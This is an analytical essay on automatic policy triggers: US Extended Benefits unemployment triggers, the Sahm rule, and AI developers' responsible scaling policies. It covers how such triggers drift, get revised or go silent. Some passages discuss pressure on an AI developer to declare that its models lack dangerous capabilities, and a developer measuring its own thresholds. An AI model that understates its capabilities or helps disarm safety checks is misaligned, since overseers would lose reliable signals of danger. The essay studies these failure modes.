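# Automatic policy triggers: who sets them and how they stop firing

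## The parts of an automatic policy trigger

An automatic policy trigger is a rule that starts a set response once a measured quantity crosses a stated threshold. Governments use triggers to lengthen unemployment benefits in a recession, and stock exchanges use them to halt trading in a crash. Since 2023, several AI companies have written triggers into their safety policies that require stricter safeguards once a model becomes dangerous enough. Triggers are attractive because people can settle a decision while they are calm, and nobody has to win the argument again during an emergency. But a trigger can also stop working without anyone repealing it, and looking at its parts helps explain how.

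The US Extended Benefits program, which is based on a 1970 federal law, gives extra weeks of unemployment insurance to people who have used up their regular benefits in a state with high unemployment. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-44* (2020), effective November 15, listed Arizona's insured unemployment rate at 5.70%, and jobless Arizonans could draw 13 extra weeks, as they had since mid-June. Three weeks later, the department's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-47* (2020) listed a rate of 4.78% and an end date of December 12 for the extra weeks. The drop below 5% was enough to end them, without anyone having to judge whether Arizonans could now find work.

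The trigger's metric, the quantity it tests, is here the insured unemployment rate, which the Hawaii Department of Labor describes as claimants in the regular program as a share of the workers the program covers. To meet the threshold, the rate must reach both 5% and 120% of its average over the same weeks of the two previous years. Arizona easily met the second condition, since its rate in December was still almost six times its earlier level. Both conditions use a 13-week window, which keeps one unusual week from switching benefits on or off but also makes the trigger slower to react. The response is up to 13 more weeks of benefits, and it ends when either condition is no longer met.

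Whoever produces the deciding data is the measurer. State agencies do that job. They calculate the rate every week from their own claims records and report it to Washington on a form for which the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Reports Handbook No. 401* (2007) supplies a worksheet. A state normally pays half the cost of the extra benefits too, so it has money riding on a number it works out itself. (Having a stake in a number is of course a long way from fiddling it.)

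The setter chooses the metric and the threshold, or can change them. Congress is the main setter here, but it left states an option. According to the National Employment Law Project (NELP, 2009), a state may add a second trigger that uses the total unemployment rate, the familiar monthly figure, with a threshold of 6.5% over three months. Arizona's total rate in the December notice was 6.9%, but its jobless workers lost the extra weeks because only the first trigger counted, and the state was below that trigger's threshold.

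The last two parts are the powers to override and revise the trigger. An override is a decision to cancel or suspend the response after the metric has met the condition. State officials can't override Extended Benefits, so the state must pay when the metric meets the condition. A revision changes the text of the rule, and revising the main trigger for Extended Benefits takes an act of Congress.

### Reasons for deciding in advance

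The most obvious reason to use an automatic trigger is speed. The National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that dates US recessions, typically identifies the start of one several months late because its committee waits for data that won't need major correction. Legislation adds further delay. *Economic Downturns* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits programs for Congress, starts its case for triggers from this delay and draws on published research and 21 expert interviews.

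Legislatures do eventually respond to recessions. Blanchard and Summers (2020), in *Automatic Stabilizers in a Low-Rate Environment*, found that Congress added its own stimulus in each of the three US recessions before the pandemic. In the 1990s it came late and did little. In the early 2000s it came fast, though largely because of a separate campaign for permanent tax cuts, and in 2008–2009 it was both fast and strong. The argument that automatic triggers act faster therefore applies mostly to the first months of a slump.

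Predictability can help even before a downturn starts. GAO points out that workers who trust that unemployment insurance will be there have less reason to cut their spending when a downturn looms, and if enough people cut back at once they make the downturn worse. But predictability can also backfire. If a slump automatically brings a tax credit for business investment, firms that see the slump coming may hold back projects until the credit arrives, and so bring the slump forward. Blanchard and Summers found in a simple model that firms' expectation of stronger demand roughly canceled the incentive to wait, so long as firms did not also expect Congress to step in later. When firms did expect that, a 20-quarter credit cut the fall in output from 1.2% to 0.6%, and a four-quarter credit cut it to a little over 0.4%.

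Policymakers may also be tempted to break a promise to act, because making it is easier than keeping it. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), the classic account of this problem, shows that it doesn't depend on politicians being weak-willed. In its example, society would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, but once the houses exist, the best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People expect this, so they build, and a government that does the sensible thing at every step ends up paying to defend a settlement it never wanted.

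The mathematics is short. Take two periods. Let $\pi_2$ be the government's policy in the second, $x_1$ and $x_2$ what people do in each, and $S$ how well society fares. A government that waits until the second period chooses $\pi_2$ so that

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}=0,$$

because by then $x_1$ is history. A government that could commit itself beforehand would choose $\pi_2$ so that

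$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi_2}+\frac{\partial x_1}{\partial \pi_2}\left[\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2}\frac{\partial x_2}{\partial x_1}\right]=0.$$

The extra term is the effect of tomorrow's policy on today's behavior. It is zero if people ignore future policy or if their behavior today doesn't affect $S$. Otherwise, deciding at the last moment gives a worse result, even when the government is well informed and means well.

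A policy trigger is usually a promise to act, unlike the useful promise in the flood plain, which is to do nothing. The same logic still applies, and AI companies have relied on it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023 that called for stricter safeguards once a model exceeded certain levels of capability. In February 2026, the company wrote that it had hoped the policy would act as a "forcing function", meaning that staff would build safeguards sooner if a launch depended on them (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic says this partly worked, and credits the policy with better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

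Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and led the 2026 rewrite at Anthropic, now thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than they looked. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) argues that a company that commits itself years ahead in a fast-moving field may be bound to measures that do little for safety or that it cannot carry out. The next thresholds seemed to require defenses against state-backed thieves, and he saw no way to build those in time without halting or nearly halting development, possibly for years. That prospect also affected the testing. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he thinks the company did not make unreasonable calls. He has an interest in defending the rewrite, but the admission is awkward for his employer, which makes it easier to believe.

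Kydland and Prescott assumed a government that knows what its policies will do. Karnofsky complains that the people who wrote the early AI thresholds did not know what theirs would do, and much of the disagreement over rigid triggers seems to be about how much the setter understood when writing them. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives another example of how a rule can misfire, on a flood plain where the river seldom floods. A strict ban on bailouts there would leave innocent families to fend for themselves.

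Some reasons for automatic rules are less high-minded. Weaver (1989), in *Setting and Firing Policy Triggers*, argued that governments adopt them partly to reduce conflict, tie the hands of their successors and avoid blame, and that the practice often politicizes the statistics. Karnofsky, writing about an AI company 37 years later, described much the same side effect, in which people start trying to influence a number once it has consequences.

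### Triggers, sliding scales and discretion

Economists call a tax or spending program an automatic stabilizer if it supports the economy in a slump without any new decision, because incomes fall and more people qualify for help. Blanchard and Summers call a measure "semiautomatic" if it starts only when some statistic crosses a threshold. They cite extended unemployment benefits as one of the few that exist, and judge that these have only a minor effect on the wider economy. They favor more such measures, partly because interest rates in 2020 were so low that central banks had little room to cut. They also argue that rate cuts take many months to work even when central banks can make them, a reason that applies whether or not rates are low.

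Ideally, the metric makes a stabilizer respond to slumps and ignore lasting changes in what the economy can produce. Using US data from 1950 to 2019, Blanchard and Summers estimated how much of the variation in output and unemployment, two years ahead, came from temporary shocks. The share was 11–25% for output and 53–81% for unemployment. They concede that temporary shocks and slumps are not quite the same thing, but the gap between the two shares is wide enough to favor unemployment. The experts GAO interviewed also chose unemployment, because its figures come out sooner.

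GAO drew four principles from its evidence, with eight design factors under them. Help should be timely, arriving when the economy needs it most. It should be temporary, ending as the economy recovers, tapering off gradually and adding as little as possible to the long-term deficit. It should be targeted, going where it does the most for the economy, reaching as many eligible people as possible, and reaching states and localities according to how hard the downturn has hit each. And it should be predictable, with the program in place before the crisis.

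These aims can conflict, as a proposal by the economist Claudia Sahm shows. Under the Sahm rule, the government would send payments to individuals once the three-month average of the national unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule would have fired near the start of each of the last three recessions. It would also have fired in July 2024, when the rise reached 0.53 points, but by October the rise had shrunk to 0.43. No money went out because Congress had never enacted the proposal. GAO uses the episode to show how hard it is to tell at the time whether such payments would be early help or a waste. GAO's own prototype, for extra federal Medicaid money, is cautious. It would fire only after the three-month average share of people in work had been lower than a year earlier in 26 states for two consecutive months.

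A progressive income tax also responds to a recession without a new decision, but it is a sliding scale, not a trigger. As incomes fall, the tax gradually takes a smaller share of them. (Tax brackets have edges, but crossing one changes only the rate on the next dollar.) Britain's Universal Credit works in a similar way: a recipient in work loses 55 pence of benefit for each extra pound of earnings, and gets it back as earnings drop. On a sliding scale, a small error in the data changes the payment only slightly, but at a threshold it can determine whether there is any payment at all. Arizona's slide from 5.70% to 4.78% ended the whole 13 weeks, while a slide from 9% to 8% would have ended none of them. This is why it matters so much who measures a metric when it is close to the threshold.

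A discretionary power has no threshold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on November 30 that the company had stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), listed Anthropic's own measures under voluntary actions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In April, Anthropic (2026) had noted in its log of changes to the scaling policy that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit, even where the policy did not require it. A company can use discretion to deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, but outsiders cannot tell beforehand when it will do so, and they cannot accuse it of breaking a promise if it never does.

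### Who sets and who measures

In fiscal policy, Congress usually sets the trigger and public agencies take the measurements. State offices count benefit claims, and the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the total unemployment rate. Fiscal triggers also include budget laws that impose automatic spending cuts, which Congress can later cancel.

Stock-market triggers, or circuit breakers, halt trading when a share index falls by a set amount. In the United States the exchanges write the rules and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves them. The metric comes directly from market prices, so nobody has to wait for a statistic or interpret one.

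Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance to give retraining and income support to workers who lose their jobs to foreign competition. Congress wrote the eligibility test, but Labor Department investigators had to decide whether trade had caused a particular layoff, relying partly on information from the employer.

In AI, the developer generally fills both roles. It publishes a safety framework, a policy that links capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability in a model) to the safeguards each one requires, and tests its own models. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since followed. Deciding whether a threshold has been met can involve a lot of judgment. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic declared in a November filing that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI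 progress, and that it based this on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A state agency could not switch on extended benefits on the basis of such expectations.

A trigger can fail through its metric when the world changes but the wording doesn't, so that the metric no longer picks up the trouble the setter had in mind. This is called drift. A trigger can also fail through its data, if the measurer cannot tell whether the metric has crossed the threshold or has reasons to prefer one answer. Or people with authority over the rule can change it, by moving the threshold, softening the response or overriding it once it is due. Some rules are much easier to change than others. Changing the main Extended Benefits trigger takes an act of Congress, while Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was the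 company's ninth version in under three years. A revision may well improve a rule, but drift, data problems and revisions can each leave a disarmed trigger, one that no longer brings its response when the condition it was built for occurs. From the outside, a disarmed trigger can look exactly like a working one whose condition has not yet occurred.

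## Telling a disarmed trigger from a quiet one

The Canada Pension Plan has an automatic trigger tied to a review every three years, in which an actuary checks whether the plan can stay solvent for the next 75 years. If it can't, and politicians can't agree on a fix, contributions go up and pensions stop rising with prices until the next review. Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, a law review article on how Congress could write laws that adjust to changing conditions, noted that this trigger had never fired.

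The plan's finances may have been sound all along, which would make it a quiet trigger, one that works but has had no occasion to fire. Or politicians may have disliked the automatic cuts enough to fix the finances first, in which case the trigger succeeded as a deterrent. But Kamin adds that political pressure on the actuary may at one point have kept it from firing. Other triggers don't fire because the setter put the threshold out of reach from the start, because someone later revised the rule, or because no one updated the rule when circumstances changed.

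### Drift and its causes

That last possibility is drift, which the political scientist Jacob Hacker studied in American social policy. *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) gives the example of a 1974 pension law with a little-noticed clause that stopped states from regulating health plans that employers financed themselves. Employers rushed to set up such plans, and the clause hindered states that later tried to cover more of the uninsured. Employers then only had to keep Congress from amending the clause, which they did fairly easily. Hacker thinks much drift persists because somebody is blocking the update, though he grants that it sometimes just happens.

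Hacker predicts that a policy is most likely to drift when it is hard to amend and hard for the people running it to adapt to new purposes. When amending and adapting it are both easy, he expects open revision. By that logic, drift would be more likely in a trigger like Extended Benefits, whose arithmetic is fixed in federal law, and revision would be more likely in an AI company's safety framework, which takes judgment to apply and which the company can rewrite by itself.

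Kamin uses "drift" more broadly, for any policy that stays in place though new conditions justify changing it, even if the cause is only a crowded agenda or a failed negotiation. This sense is more useful for diagnosing a trigger, because one can show that a rule no longer covers what it used to cover without proving that anyone wanted that.

An earlier version of the article, Kamin's *In Good Times and Bad* (2014), gives the 2009 stimulus as an example. When Congress was designing it, official forecasters expected unemployment in 2010 to be 3.2 percentage points above its normal level if the government did nothing. Kamin estimates that the gap would have been between 4.3 and 6.1 points. Congress knew within months that the slump was worse than forecast, yet it did little beyond extending measures that were about to expire. Infrastructure money, which did not expire abruptly, gradually ran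 down.

Kamin points out that Congress kept renewing the parts of the stimulus that forced a decision. This suggests that the default mattered as well as the politics, though Congress may have turned against stimulus, which polls showed to be unpopular. Legislators could also have preferred unemployment benefits to roads.

Kamin's preferred remedy for drift is the automatic trigger. But a trigger can drift too, because Congress has to pick the metric in advance and, as Kamin concedes, no formula can account for every kind of new information. Drift can make a trigger fire too easily as well as keep it from firing. In 1997, a threshold fixed in index points halted market trading after a fall that was no longer very large in percentage terms.

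### How surprising is the silence?

A little probability helps to decide when silence should cause concern. Suppose that the condition occurs at random, on average $\lambda$ times a year, and that a working trigger fires every time. The probability that it stays silent for $T$ years is then

$$P(\text{silence}) = e^{-\lambda T}.$$

A trigger that should fire once a decade on average has $\lambda = 0.1$ per year. If it still works, its chance of staying silent for 30 years is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, so 30 quiet years are reason to inspect it. The chance is 37% for ten years and 74% for three, so ten silent years would be unremarkable and three would be almost no evidence that the trigger is disarmed.

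To get from that 5% to the probability that the trigger works, we also need to guess how many triggers are disarmed to begin with. If one in ten is disarmed and never fires, ten years of silence raises the probability that a particular trigger is disarmed from 10% to 23%, and 30 years raises it to 69%.

The event rate has to come from a source other than the trigger's own record, or the test is circular. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024), counted nine recessions in the United States since 1960, or about 0.14 a year. At that rate, a ten-year gap has a probability of about 25%. No recession began in the 2010s, so a recession trigger that didn't fire in that decade was probably still working. For dangers that have never occurred, including some of the worst in AI safety frameworks, any rate is a guess.

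The formula also assumes that the rate is constant and that one event doesn't make the next more likely. Both assumptions are doubtful. For instance, a trigger that deters the condition it responds to lowers the rate, so the better it works, the more it looks disarmed.

### Running the rule again

A replay test can help to find the cause. It runs an old rule and its replacement on the same data to see when each would have fired. The Arizona figures from December 2020 make a small one, since in the same week the state was below the main Extended Benefits threshold and above the optional one. If a replacement is silent in episodes where the old rule would have fired, the revision is what silenced it. (Whether those episodes deserved a response is a separate matter.)

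We look for drift by applying the same rule to different periods. If a rule caught most of the known episodes in its first 20 years and few in the next 20, with no change in its text, it has drifted. If it missed them from the beginning, the setter chose a bad threshold or a bad metric.

Kamin ran this kind of test on a trigger that would fire when unemployment rose by at least half a percentage point over six months. It would have fired in all eleven recessions between the Second World War and when he wrote, on average three and a half months after the recession began. Outside recessions and their immediate aftermath, it would have fired only twice.

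Such results make the rule look slightly better than it is, because the person choosing the threshold already knows when the recessions were. A fair replay also needs the figures available at the time, before statisticians revised them. Even then, it can show little about deterrence, because people who knew that a trigger was in force may have behaved differently, and rerunning the numbers doesn't show what they would have done without it.

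### The Sahm rule in 2024

The Sahm rule, proposed as a trigger for stimulus payments, performed well when tested on past data, but its record since then is disputed. *The Sahm Rule Explained*, by the data vendor DatasetIQ, gives a three-month average unemployment rate of 4.13% for July 2024 and a low of 3.60%. The gap of 0.53 points is just over the half point that the rule requires.

Because no law provided for such payments, the only result was some alarming headlines. If the proposal in Sahm's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019) had been law, the government would have sent out 0.7% of GDP, or roughly $200 billion at the time.

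Until then the rule had looked very reliable. *The Case for Strengthening Automatic Fiscal Stabilizers*, a 2019 post on the economics blog Money and Banking, said the rule had given essentially no false signals since 1970. In its simulation of the Great Recession, the rule would have started stimulus in January 2008, the second month of the slump, and kept it on until November 2013. Congress began to pull back stimulus in fiscal 2011, when unemployment was still 9%. The Congressional Research Service found that the rule had fired by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960. But it also counted a false alarm in November 1976, and in 1959 and 1969 the rule fired before the recession had begun.

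Sahm herself doubted the 2024 signal from the start. On the day of the jobs figures, *This recession indicator is flashing red* (Daniel, 2024) reported that she was not worried that the country was in a recession at that moment. Three days later, *The U.S. is 'uncomfortably close' to a recession, says Sahm Rule creator* (Anstey, 2024) reported that she thought it was "uncomfortably close" to one. She explained that unemployment can rise because employers want fewer workers, as happens in a recession, or because more people start looking for work than employers can take on at once. The rule can't distinguish the two. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, made the same point to Fortune (2024) and blamed immigration. If they are right, the rule had drifted, because an unusual inflow of workers had changed what it detected even though its text was the same.

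A post on the blog MishTalk, *Claudia Sahm's Recession Denial Theory Flunks a Simple Data Test*, objected that in seven of ten recessions the labor force was larger in the third month than at the start. This shows that a growing labor force can't by itself rule out a recession, but Sahm's explanation depends on how much of the rise in unemployment came from newcomers, which the comparison doesn't measure. Econbrowser's *A Conjectured Sahm Index for November* noted that the economists Michaillat and Saez went further, arguing that a recession had been under way since March 2024.

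Later events favor Sahm's view, and the signal was probably a false alarm. DatasetIQ reported that, by April 2026, the National Bureau of Economic Research had declared no recession for 2024 or 2025. The *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, which tracks the rule's values, stood at 0.00 in September 2026, though the series has a gap because the government never published an unemployment rate for October 2025.

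The same metric can also miss a recession. The investment blog Alpha Architect quotes a simulation study that found the Sahm rule most reliable when a shock hits employment directly, and warned against reading an unsatisfied rule as proof that there is no recession.

### What the setter stands to lose

Any threshold trades false alarms against misses. Let $p$ be the probability that the danger is real, $F$ the cost of acting when it isn't, and $M$ the cost of failing to act when it is. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and waiting has an expected cost of $pM$. It is therefore worth acting when

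$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

This assumes that acting prevents the whole loss and that any loss caused by acting in a real emergency is negligible or already subtracted from $M$. If a miss causes nine times as much loss as a false alarm, so that $F=1$ and $M=9$, the right threshold is 10%.

If the setter bears the full loss from a false alarm but only a third of the loss from a miss, $M$ is 3 for that setter and the formula gives 25%. When the probability is between 10% and 25%, the setter is better off if the trigger doesn't fire, even though society would be better off if it did. This can happen without any dishonesty. An AI developer that holds back a model loses the revenue itself, while strangers would bear much of the harm from a danger it missed. The opposite bias is also possible. A setter who bears all of $M$ and a third of $F$ would act at a probability of less than 4%.

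A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each real emergency among the borderline cases. Few people would call a trigger with that record good. Kamin's unemployment trigger has a much better record, with eleven hits and two false alarms, but it is probably set too high if misses really are nine times as bad as false alarms. The comparison is rough because signals that barely cross a threshold are probably less reliable than average, and even a spotless record would not prove that the threshold is in the right place.

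Kamin thinks that in fiscal policy, missing a recession is worse than a false alarm. If a trigger releases too much stimulus, the Federal Reserve can offset it by raising interest rates, but if it releases too little, the Fed may have no room left to cut. This was a strong argument in the years after 2008, when rates were near zero. By July 2024, the Fed's rate was above 5% and the country had just been through high inflation, so a miss would have done less harm than before and a false alarm more. The best threshold had therefore changed, even if the odds of a recession at each level of unemployment were the same.

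### Which mistakes get repaired?

If false alarms and misses hurt different people, setters may also be quicker to correct one than the other. The following argument is a hypothesis, pieced together from research on other kinds of policy:

1. A false alarm has a date, and its costs arrive at once. A miss may go unnoticed for years.
2. The people whom a false alarm hurts tend to be few and organized, such as the firms that must stop trading or delay a product. The people whom a miss hurts tend to be many and scattered.
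3. Organized groups are better at getting rules changed, and at preventing changes they dislike.
4. Setters therefore repair false alarms sooner than silence, and over several rounds of revision the trigger becomes less and less likely to fire.

*The Political Effects of Policy Drift* (Galvin and Hacker 2020) provides decent support for the second and third premises. Galvin and Hacker observe that voters seldom drive updates to a drifting policy, partly because someone first has to persuade them of a complicated claim about what would have happened otherwise. The main actors are usually organized groups and politicians in key positions. Blocking an update is also easier than passing one, and harder to trace to anybody.

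But fixing a false alarm also requires changing the rule, and gridlock keeps an oversensitive statute in place as well as a silent one. Galvin and Hacker compare blocking with updating, not silence with false alarms. So the hypothesis should hold best where the setter can revise the rule alone, as an AI company can, and worst where revision takes an act of Congress.

The opposite may even be true for triggers that pay out money. When extended unemployment benefits start too early, recipients welcome them and the cost is spread over millions of taxpayers. Hacker recounts the political scientist Paul Pierson's argument that cutting a social program is hard because the losses are concentrated and the gains are diffuse. Such a false alarm might therefore go uncorrected for a long time.

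A trigger's silence also creates opposition. Galvin and Hacker argue that drift mobilizes the people it harms, including new groups that form in response, and that pressure for an update grows as the policy moves further from its purpose. In the four areas of American policy they studied, drift ended in major legislation in health care and welfare but not in labor law or disability insurance. They chose the cases to include both outcomes, so the even split doesn't show how often legislators repair drift, only that they sometimes do.

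False alarms are also easier to count than misses. A list of famous trigger repairs would be full of false alarms even if setters treated both kinds of mistake alike, because an unnoticed miss leads to no complaint or hearing. A fair test would take one set of triggers and compare the time from first false alarm to repair with the time from first miss to repair. Some of the misses would show up only in a replay.

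## What counts as unemployment in benefit extensions

Congress created Extended Benefits in 1970 so that it would no longer have to pass a special law for the long-term unemployed in every recession, but it passed another in 1971. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014) lists further emergency programs in 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002 and 2008, and Congress added another in 2020. These repeated programs are a reason to suspect that the trigger does not fire when it should. The trigger is also well suited to a replay, because Congress rewrote the rule in 1981 and changed what counted as unemployment.

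### Claimants and survey answers

The program's main metric, the insured unemployment rate, is calculated from claims for regular benefits. Its denominator is the average number of covered workers over the first four of the last six quarters, so in a sudden slump it still reflects employment from before the slump.

The total unemployment rate comes from a monthly household survey. It counts people who are out of work and looking for a job, on layoff or about to start a new job, as a share of the labor force. The insured rate covers far fewer people because it leaves out the self-employed, people entering the labor market, most people who quit, people who never apply for benefits and people who have used them up. In 2000 the national total rate was 4.0% and the insured rate 1.8%, according to the National Employment Law Project's *Background Paper on Extended Benefits* (2001).

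As the Congressional Research Service points out, the insured rate comes from the benefit system, so it changes with a state's eligibility rules and paperwork as well as its economy. But it is a full count and comes out every week. The total rate is estimated from a sample survey, which can lapse, as it did during the 2025 government shutdown.

The gap between the metrics widens in a long slump. In 2013, 26% of unemployed Americans were drawing regular state benefits, and 40% were drawing benefits of some kind, including extensions. The metric meant to show whether a state still needed to extend benefits therefore left out more than a third of the people receiving them.

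### The 1981 budget act

Some of them would have been included under the original rules. The House Committee on Ways and Means' *Expenditure Reductions Under Budget Reconciliation Process* (1981) described those rules in June, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-82* (1981), sent to the states in October, described the rules Congress had replaced them with.

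| | Before the 1981 act | After it |
|---|---|---|
| National trigger | Extra weeks in every state when the national insured rate reaches 4.5% | None |
| Main state trigger | 4%, and 120% of the average for the same weeks of the two previous years | 5%, and the same 120% |
| Optional state trigger | 5%, whatever the earlier rates | 6%, whatever the earlier rates |
| People on extended benefits | In the count | Outside the count |

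The committee had to find $9.2 billion of spending cuts for fiscal 1982 across all its programs. Its bill abolished the national trigger and changed the count but left the state thresholds unchanged, so Congress added the higher thresholds later. The committee briefly explained the arithmetic of the new count but gave no economic reason for it. The act became law in August 1981, a month into a recession that nobody had yet officially declared.

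The change in the count is easier to miss than the rise in the threshold from 4% to 5%. Consider a state with 1,000,000 covered workers, of whom 48,000 draw regular benefits and 12,000 draw extended benefits. The old count includes both groups, so the unemployment rate is 6.0%. The new count includes only those on regular benefits, so the rate is 4.8%. This is below the 5% threshold, so the 12,000 people on extended benefits lose them.

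To see how much this matters in general, let $R$ be the number of people on regular benefits, $E$ the number on extended benefits and $C$ the number of covered workers. If $s = E/(R+E)$ is the share of claimants on extended benefits, then

$$\frac{R}{C} = (1-s)\,\frac{R+E}{C}.$$

A threshold of 5% on the new count therefore equals a threshold of $5\%/(1-s)$ on the old one, where $s$ is the share of claimants on extended benefits. In the example $s$ is 20%, so the state would need 6.25% on the old count to keep its benefits, compared with 4% under the old threshold. If $s$ were 30%, it would need 7.1%.

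The longer people stay out of work, the harder it becomes to keep extended benefits available, because the official rate leaves out the people receiving them. Suppose all 60,000 claimants start on regular benefits, when the rate is 6.0% with or without extended benefits in the count. Some months later, 12,000 of them have moved to extended benefits. The official rate has fallen by 1.2 points, to 4.8%, even though nobody has found a job.

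The new count mostly makes benefits end sooner. It has little effect on when they begin, because nobody is drawing them at that stage unless Congress has already set up an emergency program. The higher thresholds affect both the start and the end, and without the national trigger, a state could no longer qualify because of a slump elsewhere. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers*, quote the economist Stephen Woodbury's verdict that the whole package "very nearly disabled the program".

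### The look-back rule

The requirement that the insured rate reach 120% of its earlier average predates 1981, and it can end benefits without any help from the count. If $u_t$ is a state's rate this year, the state must meet

$$u_t \ge 1.2 \times \frac{u_{t-1}+u_{t-2}}{2}.$$

Suppose a state's unemployment rate jumps from 3% to 5.5% and stays there. In the first year, the state needs a rate of 3.6% to qualify, and it does. In the second year, the two earlier rates average 4.25%, so the state needs 5.1% and still qualifies. In the third year, both earlier rates are 5.5%, so the state needs 6.6% and the benefits end, even though unemployment has not fallen.

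Bell and colleagues cite research that traces this rule to the difficulty and expense of adjusting every state's weekly claims for seasonal changes. Comparing each week with the same weeks in earlier years is a cheap substitute. It also serves the reasonable aim of keeping a state with chronically high unemployment from drawing recession benefits forever. But it tests whether unemployment is getting worse, when the people drawing the benefits mainly need to know whether there are jobs.

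The optional 6% trigger has no look-back, but a state can have very high unemployment and still not reach it. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for more generous benefits, lists three cases. Ohio lost its extended benefits in May 1983 with a total unemployment rate of 12.9%, and Michigan lost them a month later at 14.6%. Louisiana lost them in 1987, after the oil price collapsed, at 12.7%.

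Since 1993, states have been able to adopt the optional trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which provides 13 extra weeks of benefits at 6.5% and 20 at 8%. Its look-back test is easier to meet, because the rate only has to reach 110% of its level in either of the two previous years. But after two years of steady high unemployment, the rate no longer reaches 110% of either year's level, and benefits end under this rule as well.

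By late 2010, extended benefits were about to end in much of the country. In December, Congress let states compare their current unemployment rate with the rate in any of the previous three years instead of two. Congdon and Vroman (2021), in *Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions*, describe this as a response to unemployment that was high but had stopped rising. The option expired at the end of 2013.

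Adding a comparison year only postpones the problem. In California, extended benefits began in March 2009, when the total rate was 9.7%. They ended in May 2012, when it was 10.9%, because it was no longer far enough above its earlier levels. Nearly 100,000 people lost their payments. The official insured rate, 3.89%, was also too low to keep the benefits on. Bell and colleagues calculate that including people on extensions would have raised it to 7.56%, above the 6% optional threshold, and kept it above 6% until about September. California's benefits would then have lasted roughly four months longer.

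### Comparing the triggers

Congress asked for a comparison of the two metrics in the early 1990s. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Extended Benefit Triggers* (1994) compared triggers by how many of the people who had used up their regular benefits each would cover. The triggers based on the total rate, which Congress had recently written into law, covered substantially more of these people than the existing triggers based on the insured rate. A trigger with a look-back needed a substantially lower threshold to cover as many people as a trigger without one.

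An official Advisory Council on Unemployment Compensation reported at about the same time that look-backs made little difference to the number of states that switched on, but delayed the start and hastened the end of extensions in some of the hardest-hit states. The two findings are compatible because a state can switch on and still leave most of its long-term unemployed uncovered if it switches off too soon. Counting only how many states a trigger reaches would miss this effect.

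In 2009, during the Great Recession, Congress temporarily took over the states' half of the cost of extended benefits. Another 26 states and the District of Columbia then adopted the trigger based on the total unemployment rate, which 12 states already had. Of 25 adopting programs that answered a later survey, 21 gave the federal money as a main reason. Congdon and Vroman report an estimate that more than two-thirds of all first payments of extended benefits between 2008 and 2012 would not have been made without these adoptions. The program eventually paid $29.5 billion and reached 42 of the 53 state and territorial systems. The total-rate trigger, which many states had declined to use until the federal government covered their share, deserves more of the credit for those totals than the 1970 trigger.

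In 2020 the pandemic pushed every state except South Dakota onto Extended Benefits. Congress also created Pandemic Emergency Unemployment Compensation, a temporary program that people used after their regular benefits ran out and before Extended Benefits. The insured rate excludes people in both programs, so the official rates dropped quickly that fall as the first wave of claimants passed their 26th week.

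Minnesota's extended benefits ended on December 19, and 25,302 people collected them in the last week. The state's official rate was 4.80% at the time, but when Bell and colleagues recalculated it to include people on both extensions, they got 7.41% and rising. Using the same method for all 53 systems, they found that 32 states and territories had lost the benefits prematurely by March 28, 2021. The title of their brief gives 33, probably because Michigan was due to follow on April 17. At least 314,841 people in those places had been drawing the benefits shortly before they ended. It is unclear how many of them were left with nothing, because Congress extended the emergency program in December and again in March.

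This replay uses a broader count than the one Congress abolished in 1981. At most about 11% of Minnesota's claimants were on Extended Benefits that winter, but people on extensions of both kinds made up 35% of the rebuilt rate. Most of the gap therefore came from the emergency program, which did not exist in 1981. The old rules would also have kept Minnesota's benefits on, even without counting anyone on an extension, because the state's rate was 4.80% and the old threshold was 4%. That rate was also far above those of earlier years, so the look-back would not have ended the benefits.

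### When fewer of the jobless draw benefits

The insured rate can also fall because a smaller share of unemployed people claim benefits, which is a case of drift. The insured rate roughly equals the total rate multiplied by the share of unemployed people on regular benefits. In 2000, New Hampshire had a total rate of 2.5% and an insured rate of 0.5%. The National Employment Law Project pointed out that if that ratio had held, the state would have needed total unemployment of about 25% to reach the 5% threshold.

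In Florida, Arkansas, Arizona and West Virginia, unemployment recently rose while benefit claims fell, so a trigger based on claims would have indicated that all four labor markets were improving. The National Employment Law Project (2026) compared unemployment rates in December 2024 and December 2025 with the number of people claiming benefits in January 2025 and January 2026. Florida's unemployment rate rose from 3.4% to 4.3%, while its claims fell by 12.8%. In the other three states, unemployment rose by at least half a percentage point and claims fell by between 20% and 27%.

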